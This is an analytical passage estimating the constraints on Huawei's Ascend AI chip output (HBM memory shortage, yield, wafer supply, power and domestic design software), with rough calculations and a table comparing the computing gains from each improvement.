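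中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) summarises broker research with the best available output figure, a target of about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips for 2026. According to the research, the main constraint on the 950DT is capacity, not demand. Brokers have an interest in optimistic forecasts, but the shortage is consistent with the other reports. Huawei said the Atlas 950 cluster it announced in 2025 would have more than 500,000 chips, which would use two thirds of a year's production at that rate.

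"Capacity" could refer to processors, memory or the packaging that joins them, but there is specific evidence of a memory shortage. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Huawei told some customers to find their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Smugglers bring HBM into China through Hong Kong and hidden in decoy processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all of the world's HBM, and export controls restrict sales to China. Huawei already uses its own HBM in the 950 series, but evidently doesn't have enough to cover its needs.

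Memory will limit the next generation even more. The 750,000 950PR chips need 96 million gigabytes, which would be enough for only 333,000 of the 960DT, at 288 gigabytes per chip. Those 960DT chips would have 11% less combined computing power, even though each is twice as fast as a 950PR.

For the processors, a rough calculation can show which improvements matter most. Suppose that each 950PR needs one die of 600 square millimetres and that 40% of the dies work; Huawei has published neither figure. A wafer has room for about 90 such dies, of which 36 would work, so 750,000 chips would require about 21,000 wafers a year. If there were enough memory, these changes would add the following amounts of computing:

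| Change | Gain per year, in 950PR chips |
|---|---|
| Yield rises from 40% to 60% | 375,000 |
| A chip twice as fast arrives six months earlier | 375,000 |
| The foundry supplies 10% more wafers | 75,000 |
| Better layout shrinks the die by 5% | about 40,000 |
| Better tools raise the clock frequency by 5% | 37,500 |

Design software directly affects the last two rows, which are the smallest. It can also improve yield a little, for example by placing wires farther apart where there is room, but most of the improvement has to come from the factory. If memory is the tighter limit, a higher yield or a smaller die would not help, because there would be no memory for the extra processors.

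Electricity is a minor limit on production. At 1 kilowatt each, including cooling, 750,000 chips would need 750 megawatts, while China's power stations have a capacity of more than 3,000 gigawatts. Electricity matters more for individual data centres, since a single site can't easily obtain hundreds of megawatts. Better power analysis would help these sites by allowing chips to run at lower voltages, but its effect is hard to compare with the 134 watts per chip that Huawei says Hi-ONE saves.

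Tau EDA could even make Ascend chips slower at first. If Huawei still designs them with American software, switching to weaker Chinese programs might lower their clock frequency. In the earlier running-total circuit example, small weaknesses in several tools lowered the clock frequency by 7%. The same drop here would be equivalent to losing 52,500 of the 750,000 chips.

The strongest argument for the toolchain is the risk of delay. A design error that requires new masks delays a chip by six to twelve months, which would cancel most or all of the nine months Huawei has gained with the Ascend 960. Losing access to working design software could cause a longer delay. If a chip twice as fast as the 950PR came a year late, Huawei would lose computing power equal to that of 750,000 of today's chips, more than 14 times the loss from a 7% slower clock.
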